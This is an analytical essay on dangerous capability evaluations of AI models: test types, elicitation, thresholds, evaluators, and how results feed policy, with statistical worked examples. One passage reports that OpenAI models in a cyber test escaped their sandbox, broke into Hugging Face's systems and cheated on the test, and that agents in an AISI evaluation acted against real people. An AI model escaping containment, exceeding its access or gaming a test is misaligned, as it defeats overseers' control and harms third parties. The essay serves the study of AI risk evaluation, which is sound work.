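# What dangerous capability evaluations actually do in policy processes

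## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and where does it meet policy?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. AI companies run them before releasing a model, and government institutes run them too. Ministers, regulators, legislators and campaigners cite the results.

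"Severe" here means harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable shock to the political order, following *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists nine capabilities worth testing for, including finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, helping to build a weapon, and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its developer's computers and keeps copies of itself running elsewhere.

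*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, classes a skill as dangerous based on whether it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, not on how impressive it is. The answer therefore depends on who is using the model. A good explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a person with no centrifuges, but it may do a fair amount for a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

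### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation. Experts write questions, the model answers them, and software marks the answers. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark as one that developers commonly use. Its questions cover knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that a malicious person might want. Such tests run quickly, but they measure what a model knows, which can be quite different from what anyone could do with its help.

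In an agent task, the testers give the model tools and a goal and let it work on its own. The small tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built much larger ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

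In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand, looking for dangerous help that a fixed test would miss. For instance, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, red-teamers examined whether it could purchase certain chemical compounds.

In an uplift study, some participants attempt a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with the model, others attempt it without, and the researchers compare how well they do. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 participants did laboratory work, which found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage task. The two results are compatible, since writing a protocol is easier than carrying one out. The laboratory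 trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are old by now.

Developers tend to start with the cheapest tests and use the slower, more expensive ones only for models that the earlier tests don't clear. In the sequence the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer first checks whether the new model scores below an older one it has already judged safe. If it doesn't, experts name a bottleneck, such as the laboratory skills that a novice lacks, and the developer tests whether the model removes it. If no bottleneck remains, the developer simulates a large part of the attack from end to end. Developers often run several of these tests at once, or out of order.

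### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do, whereas propensity is what it tends to do by default. Shevlane and colleagues assign propensity to a separate group of tests, called alignment evaluations. A perfectly obedient model can be dangerous because it will help a criminal, and a disobedient one may be too weak to do much damage.

Safeguards, the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can get a model to do, are separate from the model's capabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers had not deliberately planted a route in. But AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards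 disabled, so the result shows what the models are able to do and doesn't show that any ChatGPT customer can now do the same.

The distinction between capability and propensity is clear in theory but less so in a running test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI had set out to measure capability, but the test also demonstrated propensity. AISI also reported that AI agents took sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), was ready to resume most of its evaluation work around the start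 of October. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly managed test for self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation.

### Elicitation, thresholds and frameworks

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try, so a low score may reflect a weak model or too little effort in testing. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. It can matter as much as the choice of model. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about Google DeepMind's testing, said that a few weeks of elicitation had raised scores by about 30%, while moving from one Gemini model to the next, over two or three months, had raised most of them by about 20%. AISI allowed each attempt on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), and the best model was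 still improving when it reached that limit.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy or a government's rule calls for some action. A typical one is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Companies write their thresholds into frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. By April 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had one. Some of these frameworks name the safeguards that a developer must have in place once a model reaches a threshold. Others call for a second assessment of whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable.

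Google DeepMind's tests are supposed to give a warning some time before a model reaches the critical level, so that the company can prepare. In 2024, Phuong acknowledged that the link between the tests and the threats that motivate them was "very rough", and that the company still lacked tests hard enough to show that a model had reached the critical level.

### Who runs the tests

Developers run most dangerous capability evaluations. They know the model best and have the fullest access to it. But the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies and that outsiders could not verify the results.

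Third-party evaluators, meaning bodies outside the developer, include nonprofits such as METR and the British government's AISI. METR began as ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, and under that name it tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. The British government set up AISI without regulatory powers. AISI's founding paper ruled out certifying any system as "safe" and disclaimed responsibility for release decisions. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* still said that the institute did not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

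The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, which announced in June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also tests foreign models.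 In July 2026 it and AISI published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

Intelligence agencies handle classified testing. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other departments to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government early access, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But developers cannot opt out of the assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, and they may never learn the result. Officials finalised the framework for early access in August, and in September CBS News' *White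 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they had not published it.

### A short history

The practice is only a few years old. ARC Evals and OpenAI's red-teamers were testing GPT-4 by early 2023, and in May of that year Shevlane and colleagues proposed making such tests a routine part of governance. Developers would evaluate a model during training, before release and after it, and use the results in deciding whether to continue training, how to deploy the model, what to report and how tightly to secure it. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so people at the companies whose models would be tested helped to design the proposal. The paper also listed "overtrust" among the limits of such tests, because a company could release a risky model in the belief that passing had shown it to be safe.

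Anthropic turned the idea into company policy the same year with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defines catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, treats the policy as one of the field's starting points.

Governments became involved at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK and the US both announced their AI safety institutes that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three as technical government bodies whose core work is safety evaluations and which have no regulatory powers. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.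 They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Dangerous capability evaluations were almost entirely voluntary until 2025, when the European Union's AI Act began to require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the EU as the first in the world to require such tests.

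### From a result to a decision

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview shows the path a result can take. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026. The law firm Wiggin's *Cyber Security* notes that Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it to selected users, including AISI. Mythos became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

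When AISI published this, it cautioned that it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Within days of the finding, on April 15, two British ministers published *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), which urged company leaders to improve their firms' basic security. According to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*, the ministers cited AISI's testing for the claim that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, linked to the same evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services. By mid-May the results were out of date, because a newer version of Mythos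 had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

The result's effect on decisions is harder to establish. Anthropic had already restricted the model when AISI published, so the published finding cannot have prompted the restriction, though Anthropic's own tests may have. Trump's order on cyber benchmarks came eight weeks later, and it cites no test of Mythos or any other model. The result is most clearly linked to the letters, which asked businesses to take steps that security agencies had recommended for years.

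Other results may be used more widely. A developer can delay a release, limit it to trusted users or go ahead, and it can add safeguards or tighten security around the model. An official can designate a model, as the NSA's director now has the authority to do. Legislators can write evaluations into law or cite them in support of a bill, and anyone can use them in public argument, which need not lead to a particular decision.

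In each of these places an evaluation may play one or more of three roles. It serves knowledge production when its result could change what a decision-maker believes or does. It serves advocacy when people design, choose or cite it to win support for a position they already hold. It serves legitimation when it makes a decision, or the body taking it, look justified whatever its result. The ministers' letter would be knowledge production if AISI's finding changed their view of the threat, and advocacy if they had long wanted firms to spend more on security and now had a good reason to say so.

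## How can one tell whether evidence informs, persuades or justifies?

Nobody outside the British government can tell from the ministers' letter alone which role AISI's finding played. Researchers who study how governments use expert knowledge have faced the same problem since the 1970s, in areas such as drug education and immigration. They have found that different uses of evidence tend to leave different traces.

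### Why evidence rarely settles a decision

Carol Weiss of Harvard University ran six empirical studies of what makes officials use some research and ignore the rest. In the simplest account of how research affects policy, a study supplies a fact that a pending decision needs, and the decision-maker acts on it. In 1979 Weiss called this view "wildly optimistic". AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* lists the conditions she thought this kind of use required, including a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear findings that arrive on time and don't offend strong political interests. She thought most studies had no visible effect on policy.

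In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address, Weiss told fellow evaluators that they had been writing for a "benevolent despot" who did not exist. Most decisions involve many people with different interests. Some accumulate from small steps in different offices, without anyone sitting down to weigh the evidence. People then tend to use a study that offers one best answer as "ammunition" for one side, or to neglect it.

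Weiss still thought that research had considerable influence, mostly through what she and others called enlightenment, in which ideas from many studies slowly change what officials take for granted. Officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", as Weiss wrote in a line quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*. The process can spread mistakes as easily as truths. Weiss warned that it could come to resemble "endarkenment", according to the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012).

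Evidence can take years to influence policy, as it did with DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to resist drugs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, a set of class notes from a talk by Weiss, reports that DARE reached 60–80% of school districts. Evaluations found that pupils who took the course were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Weiss's team interviewed officials in 16 districts to find out why schools kept it. Some had never expected an hour a week to change what a teenager did five years later, and valued the programme because children got to know a police officer. Anyone who checked two years after the first negative evidence would have concluded that the evaluations had no effect, but after about eight years many districts were cutting back or dropping DARE, partly because the drug crisis of the early 1980s had passed.

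Officials can also value research that challenges their agency's policy. In an earlier survey, Weiss gave mental health policymakers and administrators summaries drawn from a set of 50 studies and asked which they would rely on. To her surprise, they rated such research as more useful. Legislators, however, most commonly used research to support a position they already held.

### Research that makes an organisation look good

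Feldman and March (1981) noticed that organisations gather more information than they use and then ask for more. They explained this by arguing that using information is highly symbolic. An official who commissions a study appears to be making decisions properly.

Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, divided this symbolic use into two kinds. Knowledge can legitimise an organisation, which gains standing because others see it drawing on expertise. It can also substantiate a position by lending authority to a policy the organisation already prefers. She contrasted both with instrumental use, in which research improves what the organisation does.

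Her three functions roughly match legitimation, advocacy and knowledge production, although knowledge production also includes enlightenment, in which evidence changes beliefs without changing any particular decision. Legitimation is easy to confuse with advocacy, but it requires only that somebody ran the test, whereas an advocate needs a favourable result.

Boswell also predicted when each use would be common. Organisations judged by the effects of their work would use research to improve that work, while those judged by their statements and decisions would use research to look credible. Organisations would use research to substantiate their policy positions where people disagree about policy but agree that evidence should settle the matter.

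She tried this out on the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002, officially to supply research for better immigration policy. At first the Commission had no clear idea what the network should study. A report on asylum reception came out after the relevant directive was in force, and one on voluntary return was due several months after ministers had discussed the issue. Few policy staff knew the studies existed. Meanwhile the Commission printed glossy brochures about the network and sent them to members of the European Parliament. Boswell concluded that the network had mainly served to give the Commission legitimacy, at least in its early years. She chose the case because she expected symbolic use there, so it doesn't show how common such use is elsewhere.

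### Advisers, advocates and stealth advocates

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, classifies advisers by their own conduct instead of by how others use their advice. *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes a science arbiter, who answers a decision-maker's factual questions; an issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option; and an honest broker, who clarifies or widens the range of options. Pielke adds a "pure scientist" with no wish to engage in policy, but doubts that such people exist. He considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but objects to the stealth issue advocate, who hides a political preference behind what looks like neutral science.

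An evaluator who only reports that a model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack, for example, is acting as an arbiter. Adding that governments must therefore license such models is advocacy. It becomes stealth advocacy if the evaluator designed the test to make licensing look unavoidable and presented it as plain measurement. An honest broker would explain what might follow from full release, restricted access and delay, and leave the choice to others.

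According to *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, a commentary from 4S, a society for the social study of science, Pielke thinks experts can only be issue advocates or honest brokers when uncertainty is high and people disagree about values. Much of the argument over dangerous capabilities meets both conditions, so there is some reason to be suspicious when an evaluator claims to be only measuring.

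In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tried to detect Pielke's roles in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as comments from businesses, and those from universities 2.4 times as many. The researchers took this as a sign that civil society groups were acting as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates.

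That reading seems too generous to civil society, because a campaigner can cite forty sources for one conclusion. Tran and colleagues did not record which options a comment endorsed or how it used its sources. Their finding on self-citation is more useful. They found that 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own organisation. These commenters included businesses, universities, trade bodies and civil society groups, so an organisation's type is a poor guide to its role.

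A citation from an official does not prove influence either. In Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping control of the policy.

### Four signs

If neither a trustworthy-looking source nor an official citation shows what role an evaluation played, one has to look at how people set it up and what they did with it. Four questions help, because their answers tend to differ by role.

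| | Knowledge production | Advocacy | Legitimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | Someone who faces a decision and is unsure, or an expert working for them | Someone with a position, who picks a point in dispute | Someone who needs to show that testing took place |
| Did anyone fix the consequence beforehand? | Often: different results lead to different actions | Supporters decide what the result means once they have seen it | No, or the same action follows every result |
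| What happens to unwelcome results? | They reach the decision-maker, publicly or privately | Supporters omit or attack them | The organisation publicises the testing more than the findings |
| Could any result have changed the choice? | Yes, now or in a later decision | Perhaps the audience's choice, but not the advocate's | No |

None of these signs is enough alone. Decision-makers often don't know what to ask, so an expert who picks a better question for them isn't necessarily pushing an agenda. Weiss found that school officials would request "student test scores" whatever the issue, because that sounded respectable. A law may also dictate the question, which the National Research Council calls imposed use, so the request doesn't show whether anyone cares about the answer.

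The second sign works only if the promised consequence is specific and hard to rewrite. Frontier safety frameworks appear to meet both conditions, but a developer that can change a threshold after seeing the score has promised little. The sign also applies to people who demand more evidence before they will act. If they are sincere, they should be able to name a result that would satisfy them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985.

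DARE again illustrates the third. In 1993 researchers at RTI presented preliminary findings that the programme did not reduce drug use. DARE's leaders attacked the study in public and lobbied the federal Institute of Justice to quash it, according to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001). The institute declined to endorse the report, but said this was because of peer reviews and denied giving in to pressure. *The American Journal of Public Health* published the study in 1994.

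Secrecy alone is weak evidence of how an organisation uses research. Boswell points out that an organisation that uses research to improve its own decisions has no special reason to tell anyone. The NSA's classified cyber tests may well inform officials even if the public never sees a score, but outsiders have no way to check whether they do.

### Working out whether a result could matter

The fourth sign is the most demanding, and a numerical example makes it more precise. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm. Delay prevents that harm but does 15 units of harm itself. Without a test, the expected harm from release is 10% × 100 = 10 units, which is less than 15, so the developer releases the model.

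A test might catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test would flag 80 of the dangerous ones and 180 of the safe ones, 260 in all.

- About 31% of flagged models are dangerous (80 of 260). Releasing one has an expected cost of 31, so the developer should pay 15 and delay.
- About 2.7% of the models that pass are dangerous (20 of 740). Releasing one has an expected cost of 2.7, so the developer should go ahead.

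The developer therefore delays 26% of the time, for an average loss of 0.26 × 15 = 3.9. The test misses a dangerous model 2% of the time, which adds an average loss of 2. The total is 5.9, compared with 10 without the test, so the test is worth up to 4.1 to the developer.

If delay costs 35, the developer releases the model whatever the test finds, because releasing even a flagged model has an expected cost of only 31. The overall expected cost stays at 10, so the test has no decision value. Delaying flagged models anyway would raise the expected cost to 11.1. If delay costs only 2, the developer should delay even when the model passes.

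| Cost of delay | Best choice without a test | Best response to the test | Expected cost without test | Expected cost with test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Delay | Delay whatever the result | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | Release | Delay only if flagged | 10 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 35 | Release | Release whatever the result | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With these numbers, the test can change the choice only if the cost of delay is between about 2.7 and 30.8. Outsiders rarely know whether a company's cost falls in that range, or where. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release decisions, treats this cost as specific to each lab and release and not directly observable, so it runs through many values to find the range in which the decision isn't settled in advance.

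A developer that will release its model regardless gets no decision value from any test, however accurate. A developer that is willing to delay can also get none if it bears only part of the harm. Suppose the company would bear only 40 of the 100 in harm, because the rest falls on strangers. Its expected loss from releasing a flagged model is then 12.3, less than the 15 it would lose by delaying, so it releases. A regulator that counted all the harm and could block the release would delay it, so the same test result would change the regulator's decision but not the company's.

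Poor testing can also remove the value of a test's evidence. If weak elicitation means the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, and it still flags 20% of safe ones, a flag raises the chance that the model is dangerous to only 14%. At a delay cost of 15, the developer should ignore the flag.

When a real developer releases a model after a clean result, the release is almost no evidence of what role the evaluation played. In the main example, the developer bases its choice entirely on the result, yet 74% of the time it releases the model, as it would have done without a test. How the developer responds to a bad result, and whether it could still change course when the result arrived, are much better evidence.

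The second point matters even for organisations with good intentions. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that received findings about its deployed AI agent every fortnight but changed the production system only three times in five months. The study suggests that the firm had enough information but made too few repairs, although it could also have made only three changes because it bundled many fixes into each update.

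A test with no decision value can still teach people something. When delay costs 35, a flag doesn't stop the release, but it triples the estimated chance that the model is dangerous. That might lead the developer to test its next model earlier, or persuade an official that voluntary delay is too expensive to rely on. The calculation of decision value includes what Weiss calls direct use, but not this kind of influence, which she calls enlightenment.

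### Can the audience tell?

In *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, McFadgen and Huitema (2017) tested something close to whether officials notice when someone has designed a study to push a policy, and trust it less. They started with 147 pilot projects in Dutch environmental policy, identified 18 as experiments relevant to climate adaptation, and included 14 of those in the final analysis. In one of the 18, De Kerf, the organisers cut through a coastal dune to see whether nature could restore the area without weakening the sea defences.

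Drawing partly on Pielke, they sorted the experiments into three designs:

- In a technocratic design, experts work apart from policymakers and hand over the results at the end.
- In a boundary design, officials, experts and people outside government run the experiment together, and local knowledge counts alongside science.
- In an advocacy design, the organisers have already defined the problem and the direction they favour. They bring in people who agree and keep control of the monitoring.

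The researchers sent a survey to 510 council members and heads of policy departments. Of the 164 who replied, only 96 had heard of the experiment in their own area, and 74 completed enough of the survey for their answers to be used. These 74 rated the experiments from 1 to 5 for credibility (whether they found the work believable), salience (whether they found it relevant to policy) and legitimacy (whether they found its process fair). A score above 4 counted as high and one below 3 as low.

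McFadgen and Huitema hypothesized that technocratic experiments would score high on credibility and low on salience, that boundary experiments would score highest on legitimacy, and that advocacy experiments would be seen as salient but neither credible nor legitimate.

| Design | Experiments | Respondents | Credibility (predicted / found) | Salience (predicted / found) | Legitimacy (predicted / found) |
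|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | 5 | 24 | High / 3.9 | Low / 3.3 | Medium / 3.5 |
| Boundary | 3 | 15 | Medium / 4.5 | Medium / 3.7 | High / 4.3 |
| Advocacy | 6 | 35 | Low / 4.2 | High / 3.8 | Low / 3.9 |

Only three of the nine predictions held. The technocratic hypothesis correctly predicted only legitimacy, and the boundary hypothesis correctly predicted salience and legitimacy. The advocacy hypothesis was wrong on all three qualities, although advocacy experiments scored highest on salience. The differences between the three designs were statistically significant for each quality, but keeping experts away from policymakers made an experiment less rather than more credible to officials.

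Officials rated the advocacy experiments as highly as the average for credibility, even though the organisers had settled on a direction in advance. McFadgen and Huitema suspect that these experiments took place where nobody objected to the policy, and that the scores would fall in a real conflict. Respondents may also have flattered their own work, since those whose organisation had initiated an experiment rated it higher on all three qualities.

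The sample included only three boundary experiments, and Dutch water management is very different from AI. The survey also measured impressions rather than decisions. For evidence on decisions, the researchers cite an earlier study by Greenberg and colleagues, which found no indication that the results of American social experiments had been decisive in whether governments adopted the policies. Still, the Dutch findings are a reason not to infer that an evaluation is neutral just because officials trust it.

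### One evaluation, several roles

One evaluation can have several roles, because people in different positions use the same work differently. Boswell found this inside a single directorate. The officials who ran the migration network insisted that it informed policy, while senior officials liked its potential to support the Commission's preferences, and most of the policy staff ignored it. The network's roles also shifted from about 2004, when the Commission began to choose topics that matched its planned proposals. The network had mostly conferred legitimacy, but it then started to aim at informing policy and supporting the Commission's case.

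Even one person can use a result in more than one way. Weiss distinguished four uses of evaluation (warning of trouble, guiding improvements, reframing an issue and mobilising support) but conceded that "in practice they often blur". An official alarmed by a test result will naturally show it to colleagues who are not yet alarmed, so the same result first informs the official and then serves as advocacy.

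The National Research Council doubts that users could separate these uses in their own minds, even if asked. It therefore makes more sense to classify each use of a result, by who used it, for which decision and with what options still open, than to classify the evaluation itself. If a developer decided on release before it saw the score, the test only legitimises that release, but a hospital's security team can still learn something new from the same score.

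Advocacy can also produce knowledge. When one side cites a test, its opponents find it harder to ignore the evidence, and they may look for flaws in the method or run their own test. The council sees some merit in such contests of "my science versus your science", because over time they give evidence a larger role in the argument.

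## What can an evaluation result tell a decision-maker?

An evaluation produces knowledge only if its result gives a decision-maker good reason to believe something new. A minister or a chief executive mostly wants to know how much harm a model is likely to do. A test gives them a score on some task, and estimating harm from that score takes several inferences.

### From a score to a risk

| Inference | What one concludes | What can go wrong |
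|---|---|---|
| From score to ability | The model can do this kind of task | The questions leaked into its training data, or weak elicitation hid what it can do |
| From ability to help | A real attacker would get further with the model | The attacker lacks hands-on skill, or could have found the same help online |
| From help to harm | More attacks will succeed | Hardly anyone tries, or another obstacle stops them |
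| From harm to remaining risk | Safeguards will prevent a certain share of it | Users get round the safeguards, or somebody steals the model |

A score supports some claims about ability much better than others. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about other sciences, which the test leaves out, and very weak evidence of general scientific reasoning, which some developers have claimed on the basis of such scores. So it makes little sense to call a test valid or invalid without saying what conclusion it is meant to support.

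It is harder to infer from a model's abilities how much it would help someone. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, imagines a company chief who wants to know whether a model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. AISI had found that the best models of the time did as well as biology PhD students on questions that a web search wouldn't answer. But making anything in biology also takes working protocols, and models did far worse than PhD researchers when the start-up Future House tested whether they could work out why a laboratory protocol had failed. A model that passed that test might still be of little use to a beginner, who may not know what to ask, or may contaminate a pipette tip without noticing.

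Models have improved a great deal since then, but there is still little evidence about the people using them. The laboratory trial that CSIS cites found no significant effect of AI on completing the whole task, but with only 153 participants, it could have missed a real effect. If such a trial divided its participants evenly and 5% of those without AI succeeded, a model that doubled the success rate to 10% would produce a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

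Even a precise estimate of uplift isn't enough to determine how much harm to expect. Suppose a study shows that a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out an attack from 1% to 3%. If ten people a year seriously try, and all of them use the model, it adds 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. If safeguards keep nine out of ten from getting any help, it adds one every fifty years. The evaluation provides the two percentages, but the number of people who try has to come from another source, perhaps an intelligence agency, and probably nobody knows it very well. That number may also rise, because people who would never have tried alone might try with a model's guidance.

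The figure for safeguards requires separate tests. It also holds only while the developer controls the model, since anyone who steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can remove the safeguards.

### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

A model that completes a task in a properly run test can do that task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because someone with a better method might get the same model to succeed.

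An evaluation score can understate what a model can do. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Google researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Today's models may need less help, but the best model on The Last Ones was still improving when it ran out of tokens, so its score wasn't an upper limit on its ability either.

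Chance also limits what a failure can show. Suppose a model fails all 50 of its attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. At a success rate of 1%, that probability is about 61%, so a model with a small but real ability would quite often score zero. To find the highest success rate that the result is compatible with at 95% confidence, one sets the probability equal to 5%:

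(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The model may therefore still succeed up to about 6% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would be almost certain (99.75%) to succeed at least once. Ruling out lower rates takes many more attempts:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
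| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 299 attempts could use almost 30 billion tokens. Attempts also provide less evidence if they aren't independent. If 50 attempts are five tries at each of ten puzzles, and the model either can or can't solve a given puzzle, the testers have only about ten observations, and the figure goes back up to 26%.

These figures apply only to the elicitation the testers used. Further runs with the same prompts and tools would reduce the 6%, but would not show what the model could do with better ones.

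Small samples also make successes hard to compare. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The newer version completed it in 6 of 10, which is compatible with a rate from about 26% to 88%. These runs alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better, but it also solved a range that no model had solved before, which is stronger evidence. A single success was enough to show that a model could take over such a network.

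By December 2026, doubt in cybersecurity had largely shifted to what test results implied about real-world risk. Two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, leaving little doubt about their ability to attack that network. It was still uncertain how they would perform against live defenders, how many attackers would get access to such a model, and how well its safeguards would hold.

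### Why failing can reassure more than passing alarms

Righetti noticed that a model that failed the biology tests was probably safe, but one that passed wasn't necessarily dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart instead trust successes and distrust failures, but they are mainly asking whether a model can do the task, while Righetti is asking whether it is dangerous.

A made-up example shows how both can be right. In it, 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, take a fairly easy test. With good elicitation, almost all the dangerous models pass, and so do many safe ones. Fewer of either kind pass when elicitation is poor.

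| | Good elicitation | Poor elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 95 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Safe models that pass | 540 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it passes | 15% | 16% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it fails | 1.4% | 7.4% |

Before the test, any one model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. With good elicitation, a failure cuts that chance to 1.4%, but a pass raises it only to 15%, which illustrates Righetti's point that passing is weak evidence of danger. With poor elicitation, a failure cuts the chance only to 7.4%, which illustrates Barnett and Thiergart's point that failing can be weak evidence of safety.

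The pattern depends on the test being easy. Righetti proposes a hard test in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. If many more succeeded with AI than without it, that would be strong evidence of danger. But if nobody succeeded, a more skilled group still might. And if both groups did well, as one reader of the essay pointed out, the danger would be real but safeguards on the model would do little to reduce it.

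Righetti worried in 2024 that models might soon match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly action. Scholefield, Martin and Barten note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that he assumes somebody must prove a model dangerous, whereas others would require developers to prove it safe.

### The assumptions behind a clean result

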